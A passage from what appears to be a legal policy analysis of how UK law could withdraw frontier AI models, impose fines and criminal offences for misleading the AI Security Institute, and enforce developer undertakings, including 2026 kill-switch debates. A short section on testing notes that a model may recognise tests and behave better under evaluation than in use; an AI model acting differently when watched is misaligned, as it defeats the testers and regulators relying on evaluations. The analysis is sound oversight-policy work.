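If a business uses a copy of the model hosted by a cloud company, the developer might not be able to switch it off, and the regulator would have to serve a notice on the cloud company as well. The regulator might also struggle to find every product that contains the model. A hospital, for example, may have bought its system from a supplier that never mentioned the model. The 2005 Regulations require distributors to keep the documents needed to trace a product's origin. An AI statute could similarly require suppliers to record which model each product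 uses.

Another approach is to order the customer to stop using the model. Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would add such a power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A minister could direct an organisation that runs or supports an essential service to stop using a supplier's product, or to remove, disable or modify it, wherever the supplier is based. The minister would have to believe that using the product could create a national security risk, and that the direction was necessary and proportionate.

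The minister would normally consult both companies first, but could skip this if consulting them would harm national security. Regulations would also have to name the organisation or describe its type before it could receive a direction. In urgent cases ministers could make those regulations without waiting for Parliament, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them.

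This would work well if the government knew that an electricity company was using a dangerous model, but it would be a poor way to reach 3,000 businesses, most of which provide no essential service. The FCA could impose a requirement on the bank under section 55L, and might well act faster than a minister.

### An open-weight model that people have already copied

If the developer has published the model's weights, a regulator can make the model harder to find but cannot withdraw it. The developer could obey a notice by deleting its download page, British websites could remove their copies, and foreign ones might do so if asked. None of this would affect copies that people had already downloaded.

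A recall notice requires a company to make reasonable efforts to get a product back from consumers. A developer whose model has been downloaded may not know who has the file, and anyone who returned it could keep another copy. Keeping a recalled kettle mostly endangers the owner's household, but someone may keep a recalled model because they want the ability that led to the recall.

Website owners could use the model's hash to search for exact copies. But they would miss any copy that someone had compressed or fine-tuned, and people routinely do both to open-weight models. The developer could publish a safer version but could not make anyone replace the old one.

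An order barring British cloud companies from running the model would be more useful. The largest models need specialised hardware that few people own, so the order would put this one beyond the reach of most casual users. It would not stop a hostile government, a criminal group with its own servers or anyone willing to rent a machine abroad.

Parliament could go further and make it a crime to possess a copy. That would give police a reason to seize copies they found, but they would rarely know where to look. The law would also need exceptions for researchers studying the danger.

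Making the developer legally responsible does not solve the problem either. Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre used an open-weight model, the model's developer could fall within the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a critical supplier. The regulator could then send the developer an order, but the developer could not switch off the energy company's copy, so the energy company would have to do it.

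### The 2026 dispute over an emergency shutdown

When Parliament debated withdrawal powers in 2026, it mainly discussed a blunter measure, a ministerial power to shut down AI systems or the data centres that run them. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records that on 2 June Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, named AI and data centres, alongside climate and nature, as one of two types of national emergency that needed long-term planning.

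UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* sets out his proposal. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru. It would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order a shutdown. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of an important computer network. The compromise would also have had to pose a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale harm to life or disruption to essential services. The minister could have acted without court approval, but would have had to report to Parliament within seven days.

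The regulations would have required data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators would have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Failing to meet these requirements would have been an offence, but the amendment did not expressly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown order itself, so the regulations would have needed to provide a sanction.

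If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing the offence, or was about to, officials could have closed the premises or turned off the systems. The operator could have gone to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* says operators would get as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge the decision. But the amendment requires only written notice of "the action taken" as soon as reasonably practicable, so the systems would probably be off before a judge heard the case. Turning them off before a hearing is defensible in an emergency, especially if the court can compensate the operator for a mistake.

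The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) quotes Sobel as saying that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them. He also quoted the government's view that they "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". That is a reason to protect data centres from a runaway AI system, but also to be careful about switching a data centre off, because doing so could disrupt essential services.

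Sobel's amendment never came to a vote. MPs rejected the three others they voted on that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and then passed the bill.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, revived the idea in the Lords in early September, after the Hugging Face attack made it seem less far-fetched. His amendment also covered data centres. He called it a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the bill was then in committee. Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, where the bill was being considered, so his amendment could not have passed there over the government's objection.

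The government objected on 11 September, when a spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) also reports Lord Clement-Jones's argument for the amendment, which was that the government lacked a clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown. The spokesperson did not dispute this in the reply.

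The supporters were mostly concerned with machines in Britain, although the government was right that a British order would do little about a model running in Virginia or copied onto thousands of private computers. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, had supported Sobel's version, arguing that attackers might use British data centres or that someone might develop superintelligent AI in one. He thought Britain could not be sovereign over AI if it could not "pull the plug" on threats on its own soil.

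Sobel's amendment might not have covered either situation. It applied only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A criminal's private copy of a model would arguably fall outside that definition, as would a model still in development. The amendment also required a network compromise to have already happened. Better drafting could fix these problems, but as written the power was best suited to an attack involving a popular AI service running in Britain.

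Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, supported the Lords proposal but said it "only solves half the problem" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). He was more worried that foreign companies and governments could cut Britain off from technology it relies on. Civo would benefit if British organisations moved away from its American competitors, but the June directive had already shown the risk was real.

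On 19 October, UK ministers tabled a clause intended to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, expressly allows the European Commission to order a model's withdrawal.

A narrower British power could avoid some of the objections to a kill switch. It would let a regulator order a developer or host to disable one model, or one of its functions, for up to 14 days on evidence of a specific danger. Any extension would need a court's approval. If a prompt got a model to help with making a nerve agent, the regulator could act without closing a data centre, and a hospital's appointment system could keep running.

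## Civil penalties

The hypothetical developer could ignore an access notice, release its model during a hold, or refuse to disable a dangerous function. British regulators usually respond to such defiance with a civil penalty. Some existing rules would allow a fine of £4 billion on a developer with £40 billion of annual revenue, while others would cap it at £18 million, less than four hours of that revenue.

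### The statutory ceilings

| Breach | Ceiling | Hypothetical developer |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act, by the provider of a regulated service | The greater of £18 million and 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, including any daily penalty | £4 billion if all its revenue qualifies |
| Online Safety Act, by anyone else | £18 million | £18 million |
| DMCC Act, competition requirements | 10% of worldwide turnover; for some requirements, also 5% of daily turnover for each day | £4 billion, in some cases plus £5.5 million a day |
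| DMCC Act, investigative requirements | 1% of worldwide turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day | £400 million, plus £5.5 million a day |
| FCA rules | None | Whatever the FCA considers appropriate |

The word "qualifying" in the first row makes a large difference to the maximum penalty. Ofcom counts only the global revenue a company earns from the relevant parts of its regulated services, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025). The regulations that define this revenue took effect on 8 October 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025). If the hypothetical developer earned a quarter of its revenue from a regulated chatbot and the rest from selling model access to businesses, its maximum penalty would be £1 billion. A developer with no regulated service would face a maximum penalty of only £18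 million for ignoring an information notice from Ofcom.

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* bases fines on the worldwide turnover of the whole corporate group, so under the same rule a developer could not reduce its fine by putting its London office in a separate company. Lewis Silkin's *Turnover and control regulations made under DMCC Act 2024* (2024) lists the regulations for calculating turnover for several of the CMA's powers.

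The higher penalty tier covers breaches of the rules and orders the CMA makes for designated companies. The lower tier covers failures during an investigation, such as ignoring an information notice or giving a misleading answer. The CMA can impose a daily penalty on a company that withholds documents, but only a fixed penalty for breaking a conduct requirement, a rule the CMA has written for that company.

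Daily penalties under the Act have no overall limit. For the hypothetical developer, they would reach £400 million after 73 days and £4 billion after two years. The CMA's older caps for procedural breaches were much lower. The National Law Review gives them as £30,000 and £15,000 a day, and the developer earns £15,000 in about 12 seconds.

### From the ceiling to a likely fine

Schedule 13 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires penalties to be appropriate and proportionate, so Ofcom cannot impose the maximum by default. It must consider the company's evidence, the effects of the breach, and any steps the company has taken to comply or remedy the breach. Ofcom cannot impose more than it proposed in its provisional notice, so it has to decide early how serious the breach is.

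The "effects" of refusing a safety test are hard to assess, because the refusal prevents anyone from finding out whether the model was dangerous. The CMA's *Administrative Penalties* (2024) avoids this problem by treating damage to the investigation as a harm in itself, including delay, extra cost and the risk that the CMA reaches a different decision for lack of information. An AI statute should treat lost testing time the same way, or a developer could argue for a small fine because no harm had happened yet.

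The FCA has no ceiling but publishes a formula, set out in the FCA's *DEPP 6.5A The five steps for penalties imposed on firms* (2013). Suppose a regulator applied it to the hypothetical developer for deliberately releasing its model in Britain 21 days before a hold ended:

1. The regulator takes away the financial benefit of the breach. If the new model accounts for £200 million of annual British revenue, the early sales came to about £11.5 million, and the profit was presumably lower.
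2. It takes 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of "relevant revenue", depending on how serious the breach was. Deliberate breaches tend to fall into the top two levels. On £2 billion of British revenue, 15% is £300 million.
3. It adjusts that figure for aggravating and mitigating factors, such as cooperation and past conduct. A 10% increase would bring it to £330 million.
4. It can add more if the total would not deter this company or others, including where such breaches are hard to detect.
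5. It gives a discount if the developer settles, though not on the money taken in the first step.

The result is about £340 million before any deterrence increase or discount. But relevant revenue means revenue from the products or business areas connected with the breach. If the regulator counted only the new model's £11.5 million of sales, the second step would produce £1.7 million instead of £300 million, and zero for a model not yet on sale. The FCA can use another measure when revenue is a poor guide to harm, but Parliament would do better to specify the developer's entire revenue from AI than leave the parties to argue about which revenue counts.

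Lawyers disagree about whether regulators should use formulas to set penalties. The FCA's method dates from 2010. Its predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, adopted it after the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulator's decisions, became uneasy about the lack of guidelines. Ashurst's *Should the FCA redefine its fining policy?* (2024) argues that the FCA routinely ignores the method and should abandon it. The FCA seems to disagree, since the reforms it proposed in *Changes to our penalty and decision-making policies* (2026) mostly concern individuals. Instead of using a formula, the CMA assesses penalties for procedural breaches "in the round", according to Ashurst's *DMCC Act*.

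A published method for calculating fines would be safer for a new AI regulator, because a court could check whether the regulator had followed it. But it would also let developers estimate the fine for disobeying in advance. The FCA's fourth step helps with this problem by allowing a larger fine when the formula produces one that a company would willingly pay.

### When refusing a test would pay

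If the regulator could impose penalties like those in the DMCC Act for investigative failures, a developer that cared only about money would be better off refusing a test whenever compliance would cost more than 5% of its revenue over the same period. This calculation leaves out the fixed penalty.

A tenth of the developer's British revenue depends on the new model, so an ordinary delay to its release in Britain costs the developer about £550,000 a day. The daily penalty is ten times as much.

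A developer has more reason to refuse the test if it fears that AISI will find a fault that takes four weeks to fix, and that it would then have to postpone the launch everywhere. If a tenth of its worldwide revenue depends on the new model, the delay costs £11 million a day, or £307 million in all. Four weeks of daily penalties come to only £153 million, so the developer would save about £150 million by refusing.

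Adding the fixed penalty of £400 million raises the cost of refusal to £553 million, which reverses the result. Refusing would then save money only if the delay lasted more than 73 days, which is longer than the maximum hold suggested earlier of 35 working days (about 49 calendar days).

However, this assumes that the regulator acts immediately and imposes the maximum. Under section 90 of the DMCC Act, the daily penalty cannot start until the CMA serves a provisional penalty notice, and it normally stops on the day the company complies. The CMA's first fine under its new powers was against Euro Car Parks for ignoring an information notice, and the CMA served the provisional penalty notice about three months after the information notice. Slaughter and May's *CMA imposes fine on Euro Car Parks* (2026) reports that the CMA imposed 75% of the maximum fixed penalty and no daily penalty.

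At that pace, the hypothetical developer could refuse the test, release the model on day 20, hand it over when the provisional notice arrived and owe no daily penalty. A fixed penalty at 75% of the ceiling would be £300 million, slightly less than the £307 million it had saved. If the fine arrived after 16 months, as Facebook's did in the Giphy case, and the developer could earn 10% a year on its money until then, the fine would be worth about £264 million at the time of the refusal, so the developer would gain roughly £40 million by breaking the law.

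The simplest remedy is to start the daily penalty when the developer misses the deadline. To avoid punishing a company with a good reason for missing it, the regulator could cancel the accumulated penalty if it accepted a "reasonable excuse", a defence the DMCC Act already allows. A binding American order would be a strong candidate for such an excuse, unlike an informal request.

A company should not be able to reduce the regulator's time by stalling. The CMA can extend some of its deadlines when a company fails to provide information, and the proposed hold would likewise not start until AISI had access.

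### The chance of getting caught

AISI would notice an open refusal at once, but it might never learn that a developer had hidden a test result. In the standard model, set out by the economist Gary Becker in 1968, a rational offender compares the gain from breaking a rule with the punishment multiplied by the probability of receiving it. A £400 million fine with a one-in-five chance of being imposed therefore deters about as much as a certain fine of £80 million.

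Suppose a developer gains £307 million by hiding a result that would have caused the four-week worldwide delay. If the maximum fine is £400 million, the developer can expect to profit from hiding the result unless the chance of receiving that fine is above 77%. Raising the maximum to £4 billion lowers the chance needed to remove that expected profit to about 8%.

The DMCC Act puts false information in the 1% tier, alongside late answers. That may be adequate for the CMA, which can often check a company's account against evidence from its competitors and customers. AISI would have fewer ways to check what happened inside a developer's laboratory, so the 10% ceiling should apply to developers that mislead it. The regulator should have to prove that the developer knew the information was false or did not care whether it was true.

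Improving detection may be cheaper than raising fines. In Becker's calculation, doubling the chance of detection from 10% to 20% has the same effect as doubling the fine. Comparing the hashes of the tested and released models would help, as would protecting employees who report concealment. Better detection also makes penalties fairer, because the regulator does not have to punish one developer heavily to make up for those it failed to catch.

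### Collecting the money

A common objection to very large fines is that regulators rarely collect them. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom could ask a UK court to enforce a penalty against the hypothetical developer's UK assets. But most of the developer's money is in the United States, and Ofcom would probably need an American court's help to reach it.

The developer's British business gives it a reason to pay a fine voluntarily, but only if staying is worth more than the fine. If it makes a 25% profit on its £2 billion of British revenue, it earns £500 million a year in Britain. It would probably pay £400 million to stay, but it might leave rather than pay £4 billion, which is eight years of British profits. Above some level, raising the maximum fine adds little deterrence, at least for a company with few assets in the country. That level is hard to predict because leaving could also damage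 the developer's reputation with investors and with customers elsewhere.

A penalty on an individual is easier to collect if that person lives in Britain. The DMCC Act allows penalties of up to £30,000, plus £15,000 a day, on a senior manager who fails without reasonable excuse to prevent certain breaches. These sums are small for an AI executive, and the person named might be a manager in London who had no control over a decision made in California. An AI statute should require the developer to name someone with authority over the model.

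### Developers with little revenue

A percentage of revenue is a poor basis for fining a laboratory that has raised £1 billion from investors and sold nothing. The Online Safety Act caps fines at £18 million or a percentage of revenue, whichever is greater, so a provider with no revenue can still be fined up to £18 million. If a provider's first accounting period has not ended, Ofcom can estimate its likely revenue. Under the consumer law part of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a company with no revenue that ignores an information notice faces much lower maximum fines of £30,000, and £15,000 a day.

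Neither amount suits frontier AI especially well. A fine of £18 million could bankrupt a small start-up but might not deter a laboratory with £1 billion in the bank, while £30,000 would deter almost no developer able to train a frontier model. Parliament could add a third way to set the maximum fine, such as 10% of what the developer spent on training the model. If training had cost £500 million, the maximum would be £50 million even if the developer gave the model away. The regulator would need the developer's accounts and computing bills, but these are ordinary documents that an information notice could cover.

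### Damage that a fine cannot undo

If an untested model helped someone carry out a biological attack, fining the developer would not help the victims, and the damage could easily exceed everything the developer owned. Once a fine is large enough to bankrupt a company, increasing it has no further effect on that company.

Under section 101 of the DMCC Act, anyone who loses money because a company has broken a conduct requirement can sue it, and the court must accept the CMA's finding of a breach once that finding is final. A similar rule for AI could let a hospital recover the cost of a cyberattack if it could prove that the developer's breach caused the attack, though it would often be difficult to prove that a test the developer had refused would have prevented it.

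This is a reason to fine developers for refusing tests, missing deadlines and lying, rather than waiting to punish them for a disaster. The regulator can establish those breaches before anyone is hurt, and a fine can usually exceed the financial gain from them. But a developer that expects to dominate the industry by releasing first might consider even a £4 billion fine worth paying. AISI would then need the power to stop the release.

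## Criminal offences for obstructing or misleading the tester

The threat of prison can deter executives whose company would treat even a large fine as a business cost. Ofcom, the FCA, the CMA and HSE can all rely on criminal offences as well as civil powers, mostly against people who lie, destroy evidence or obstruct inspectors.

### What is already a crime

The table covers the Online Safety Act 2023, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA), the Competition Act 1998 and the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The prison terms are the maximum a higher court can impose, unless the table mentions magistrates. The court can impose a fine instead of, or as well as, a prison term.

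| Conduct | Act | State of mind | Specific defence | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to answer | Online Safety Act, s 109 | None required | Answering in time was not reasonably practicable, and the recipient has since taken all reasonable steps | Fine |
| | FSMA, s 177 | None required | Reasonable excuse | Two years, as contempt of court |
| | Competition Act | Not a crime since 2014 | | |
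| | Health and Safety at Work Act, s 33 | None required | None | Two years |
| Giving false information | Online Safety Act, s 109 | Knowing or reckless | None | Two years |
| | FSMA, s 177 | Knowing or reckless | None | Two years |
| | FSMA, s 398 | Knowing or reckless | None | Fine |
| | Competition Act, s 44 | Knowing or reckless | None | Two years |
| | Health and Safety at Work Act, s 33 | Knowing or reckless | None | Two years |
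| Destroying or concealing evidence | Online Safety Act, s 109 | Intended to keep it from Ofcom | None | Two years |
| | FSMA, s 177 | Knew or suspected that an investigation was likely and the document relevant | No intention of concealing the facts | Two years |
| | Competition Act, s 43 | Intentional or reckless, after a demand for the document | None | Two years |
| Obstructing an officer | Online Safety Act, s 112 (copying documents) | Intentional | None | Two years |
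| | FSMA, s 177 (warrants) | Intentional | None | Three months in the original Act, from magistrates |
| | Competition Act, s 42 | Intentional | None | Fine, or two years if the officer has a warrant |
| | Health and Safety at Work Act, s 33 | Intentional | None | Less than a year, from magistrates |

The Acts differ most in how they treat a company that fails to answer. Ofcom can seek a prosecution. Under section 177 of FSMA, *Offences* (2019), the regulator reports the failure to a court, which can punish the company's directors as well as the company. Parliament abolished the CMA's equivalent offence in 2014 and left only civil penalties. It did the same for digital markets in 2024, creating offences of destroying information, lying and obstructing officers but none for a late answer. The CMA's approach would suit AISI better, because a late answer often has an innocent explanation and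 a civil penalty is usually quicker than a trial.

The Acts mostly agree on lying. Broadly, a person is reckless if they know the information may be false and unreasonably take that risk. The explanatory notes to *Section 177* of FSMA give two years in prison as the maximum sentence for misleading a financial investigator. The offence in section 398, *Miscellaneous offences* (2025), covers requirements to which no other FSMA offence about giving information applies, but it is punishable only by a fine. Oddly, the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows two years in prison for a lie in a written answer to Ofcom but only a fine for the same lie in an interview.

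An AI statute should make it an offence to provide information that is "false or misleading", as FSMA does, and not only "false" information, as the Online Safety Act does. A developer could mislead the tester by truthfully reporting that its model failed 95 of 100 biology tasks without mentioning that the other five were the dangerous ones.

The offences for destroying evidence differ mainly in when the duty to keep it begins. Ofcom's offence covers only material that a notice requires, so a developer could delete a bad result the day before it expected a notice. FSMA's offence can apply as soon as someone suspects that an investigation is likely. In 2024 Parliament gave the CMA a similar rule, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Duty to preserve documents relevant to investigations*. AISI would test models routinely, without investigating anyone, so under its regime the duty should begin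 when a developer sets a release date.

Many AI developers could not commit the offences in section 109 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which apply only to notices that Ofcom gives to providers of certain online services, such as social media platforms and search engines. Ministers could perhaps extend section 109 using a power in section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but only to deal with illegal AI-generated content or the use of AI in certain serious crimes. They must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they produce draft regulations first.

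### When a company is guilty

Proving that a company lied is harder than proving that it missed a deadline, because the prosecutor has to show that a particular person knew the answer was false and that the law attributes that person's guilt to the company.

Under the old rule, that person had to be the company's "directing mind and will", which in practice usually meant a member of the board. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop had advertised a cheap packet of washing powder that was no longer on the shelves. The House of Lords held that the shop manager's failure to check was not Tesco's own failure, so Tesco escaped conviction. Directors of larger companies were less likely to know what had happened.

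The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 replaced this test for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. Under the new test, a company was guilty if a senior manager committed the offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 repealed that provision and extended the new test to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing or organising a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to do so. The hypothetical developer's head of safety would probably qualify, but an engineer who uploads files to AISI would not.

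The company cannot defend itself by showing that it tried to prevent the crime, and it can be guilty even if the senior manager did not mean to benefit it. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the example of a manager who steals from the company and thereby makes it guilty of fraud. That seems harsh, but it is less worrying for AI testing, because a manager who deceives a regulator about a model is usually trying to help the company sell it.

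An American developer can avoid liability under section 250 only if all the conduct took place outside the UK and the developer would not have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself. O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) warns that this exception may not protect conduct abroad that is aimed at the UK. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, also thinks it offers limited protection. If the developer's head of safety emails a false report from San Francisco to AISI in London, lawyers could argue over whether any of the conduct happened in the UK. Parliament could avoid that argument by expressly applying the new offence to false answers sent from abroad.

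### The named senior manager

Section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* creates a separate offence for a senior manager whom a company names in response to an Ofcom notice. The prosecutor must prove that the company committed an information offence and that the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The manager faces a fine if the company only failed to answer, and up to two years in prison if it lied, destroyed evidence, or encrypted its answer to stop Ofcom from understanding it.

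Managers have a defence if they did not know the company had named them, if they held the job too briefly to prevent a failure to answer, or if they were not senior managers when the company lied or destroyed evidence. These defences are reasonable, but they could give a developer a reason to change the named person often. An AI statute could keep the last person named responsible until the regulator accepts a successor.

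Officers whom the company has not named can also be liable if the company commits an offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect, as RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* explains. Section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act has a similar rule. Neglect is the easiest of the three grounds to prove, because the officer need not have known about the offence.

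Section 120 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* gives some protection to people whom Ofcom compels to answer questions. Prosecutors generally cannot use their answers against them, except to prove that they lied or if they later contradict those answers in evidence. The protection also covers explanations that officers demand during a search, although the Act's schedule on entry does not itself contain it.

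An executive in California could probably ignore an offence that carries only a fine, because the extradition treaty between Britain and the United States covers only conduct that both countries can punish with a year or more in prison. A two-year maximum sentence would meet that requirement in Britain, but an American court might not regard lying to a British regulator as a crime in the United States.

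### Hard cases in model testing

Suppose the hypothetical developer gives AISI a version that scores 40% on a test of biological skills, then releases one that scores 70%. If the head of safety wrote that AISI had the release version, knowing it did not, they would be lying. A court might not accept that a model is "information", so the offence should be based on the written statement that comes with it.

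If the developer decided on further training a week after the test, the statement was true when the head of safety made it, though the developer may have broken its duty to report changes. Prosecution is harder if the training team had already planned the extra work and the head of safety never asked. A prosecutor would have to show that the head of safety knew the statement might be wrong, and a careful executive may leave no evidence of that. The statute could require the signatory to confirm that they had asked the training team about planned changes. A false confirmation would be much easier to prove.

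If an engineer secretly substitutes the weaker version and every senior manager believes the statement, the engineer may be guilty, but the company is not, because no senior manager has committed the offence. Parliament closed a similar gap for bribery by making a company guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe and the company lacked adequate procedures to prevent this. A comparable offence of failing to prevent deception would work well here. Reasonable procedures might include logging which file went to AISI and having a second person check it, which would cost a frontier developer little.

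Withholding an internal evaluation is a crime only if the developer was required to hand it over. If AISI asked for "your biological safety report", the developer could leave out an alarming draft without lying. If AISI instead asked for every evaluation of biological skills, leaving one out would be a failure to answer, and claiming that the answer was complete would be a false statement. Deliberately concealing the evaluation might also count as suppressing it under a rule like Ofcom's, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison instead of a fine. The draft access notice should therefore ask for all results in a defined category and require the developer to certify that nothing is missing.

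A model may also behave better under test than in use, even if no one at the developer intended this. The model cannot commit a crime, because the law does not treat it as a person. The developer has not lied if it supplied the right version and disclosed what it knew. Punishing developers in such cases would give them a reason not to look for this behaviour.

A developer's own researchers may have found that the model recognises tests. A senior manager who has read those findings and still tells AISI that the test results reliably show how the model behaves in ordinary use may well be reckless. AISI should ask directly for any evidence that the model behaves differently when tested, so that the developer cannot stay silent about it.

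### How often prosecutors bring cases

Regulators do not seem to publish separate totals for these offences, but prosecutions appear to be rare. HSE prosecutes a few hundred cases in a typical year, mostly for unsafe work rather than for obstructing inspectors.

The FCA prosecuted Konstantin Vishnyak, a former banker, for deleting WhatsApp from his phone in 2018 during an insider dealing investigation. A jury acquitted him in 2020, even though section 177, unlike many offences of dishonesty, requires defendants to show that they did not intend to conceal the facts. Even apparently simple cases can therefore fail. A verdict that took about two years would also come far too late to help AISI test a model before release.

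The senior manager test in the 2023 Act made companies easier to convict and came into force in December 2023, but prosecutors had not brought any proceedings under it by May 2026, according to Slaughter and May. The firm also points out that prosecutors cannot use deferred prosecution agreements for most offences outside economic crime. These agreements let a company avoid a conviction by paying a penalty and meeting other conditions. Without that option, a prosecutor with a good but uncertain case against an AI developer may prefer to do nothing.

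A rarely used offence may still deter people, because even a small chance of two years in prison is a serious threat to a well-paid executive. The offence may also make an employee refuse to sign a false statement. But an AI regulator could not rely on prosecution as its normal response. In merger cases, the CMA cannot obtain a conviction for destroying documents if it has already pursued a civil penalty for the same act. A similar rule would let the AI regulator choose the faster route without punishing anyone twice.

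### The arguments in the House of Lords

In March 2026 Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed making it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or offers advice on it. Her amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would also have covered a supplier that had not assessed these risks or had failed to reduce them. She cited research by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate in which eight out of ten chatbots would help with scenarios such as a school shooting. Peers backed her by 203 votes to 148 (de Wolfe, *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism*). The headline overstates the vote's effect, because a Lords amendment needs the Commons' agreement before it can become law.

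Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, objected that the amendment would criminalise people who had no intent or knowledge. He was also concerned that it treated risk assessment and mitigation as a defence, and said it would apply only to UK-based companies. The government preferred the power that became section 248, which it considered flexible enough for a fast-moving technology. Kidron replied that this "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection".

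Hanson's first objection is strong when the crime depends on what a chatbot tells a stranger, since nobody can predict every answer. It does not apply to an executive who knowingly gives AISI a false test result. His point about overseas companies is harder to answer, because offences enforceable only in Britain might be used against London staff who had not made the decision.

Peers returned to the subject in September while debating the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Kidron and Baroness Ludford wanted senior executives to face personal civil liability for some failures, and argued that cultural change has to start at the top. They pointed to similar rules in finance and European cybersecurity law. Lord Clement-Jones thought highly paid executives should accept personal responsibility. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that the bill already allowed fines of up to £17 million or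 4% of turnover, and that later regulations would require boards to oversee cybersecurity (SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*).

Lloyd's answer is less convincing for frontier AI, where a developer may gain more from deception than it expects to lose in fines. Personal civil liability for executives would help, but a company might reimburse them unless the law prevented it. The case for a criminal offence is therefore fairly good if the offence covers only deliberate or reckless deception, destruction of evidence and obstruction.

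Even a narrow offence could make testing less useful, because engineers might ask a lawyer to check every message they send to AISI. Parliament could reduce this risk by applying the false information offence only to formal answers and signed statements. An engineer could then tell a tester informally that a safeguard seemed weak without risking prosecution for being wrong.

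## Binding undertakings and requirements written for one company

A developer can be fined or prosecuted only for breaking a rule, and AISI currently relies almost entirely on promises. British regulators have several ways to turn a company's promise into a legal duty. The CMA can also write rules for a single company, whether or not the company agrees.

### What developers have promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, lists the four main pledges. The companies pledged to assess a frontier model's risks throughout its life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they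 would stay within those thresholds, and establish a process to follow if a model exceeded them. None of these pledges obliges a company to give AISI a model.

The Tony Blair Institute thought the pledges were sensible but warned that not all of them would be easy to turn into law. For example, if Parliament simply made the pledge on thresholds binding, a developer could comply by setting thresholds that no model was likely to reach.

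Four developers had separately promised access at Bletchley, but Politico reported the following April that three had not yet provided it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Some of the three may have had no new model to test. When Computer Weekly asked the government whether voluntary commitments were enough, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The government has since signed memorandums of understanding with developers including Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are statements of intent, not enforceable contracts.

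The newest promises could give testers much deeper access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see a model long before its release. But no British law governs who the evaluators are, what they may see, whom they may tell or how long they stay.

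If a developer breaks one of these promises today, AISI can complain and MPs can summon the company's executives. Consumer law might help if a company advertised a safety promise it was not keeping, but probably only if the claim affected customers' decisions. When Anthropic left AISI out of its testing of Mythos 5.1, nobody suggested it had broken the law.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

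An undertaking is a promise that a company offers to a regulator and that becomes legally enforceable once the regulator accepts it. Some statutes call it a commitment. British regulators can accept undertakings in several situations.

| Type of promise | When the company offers it | What it hopes to avoid | If it breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment under section 31A of the Competition Act 1998 | During an investigation, before any decision that it broke the law | A finding against it and a fine | A court order or a fine; the CMA can reopen the case |
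| Undertaking in lieu of a merger reference | After the CMA's first review finds that a merger may harm competition | A much longer investigation, which could end in a ban | A court order or a fine |
| Commitment under section 36 of the DMCC Act | During an investigation into whether it broke a conduct requirement | A finding against it and an enforcement order | A fine; the CMA can open a new investigation |
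| Voluntary requirement under section 55L of FSMA | At any time, though often at the FCA's suggestion | A requirement that the FCA imposes on its own initiative | FCA disciplinary action, such as a fine |

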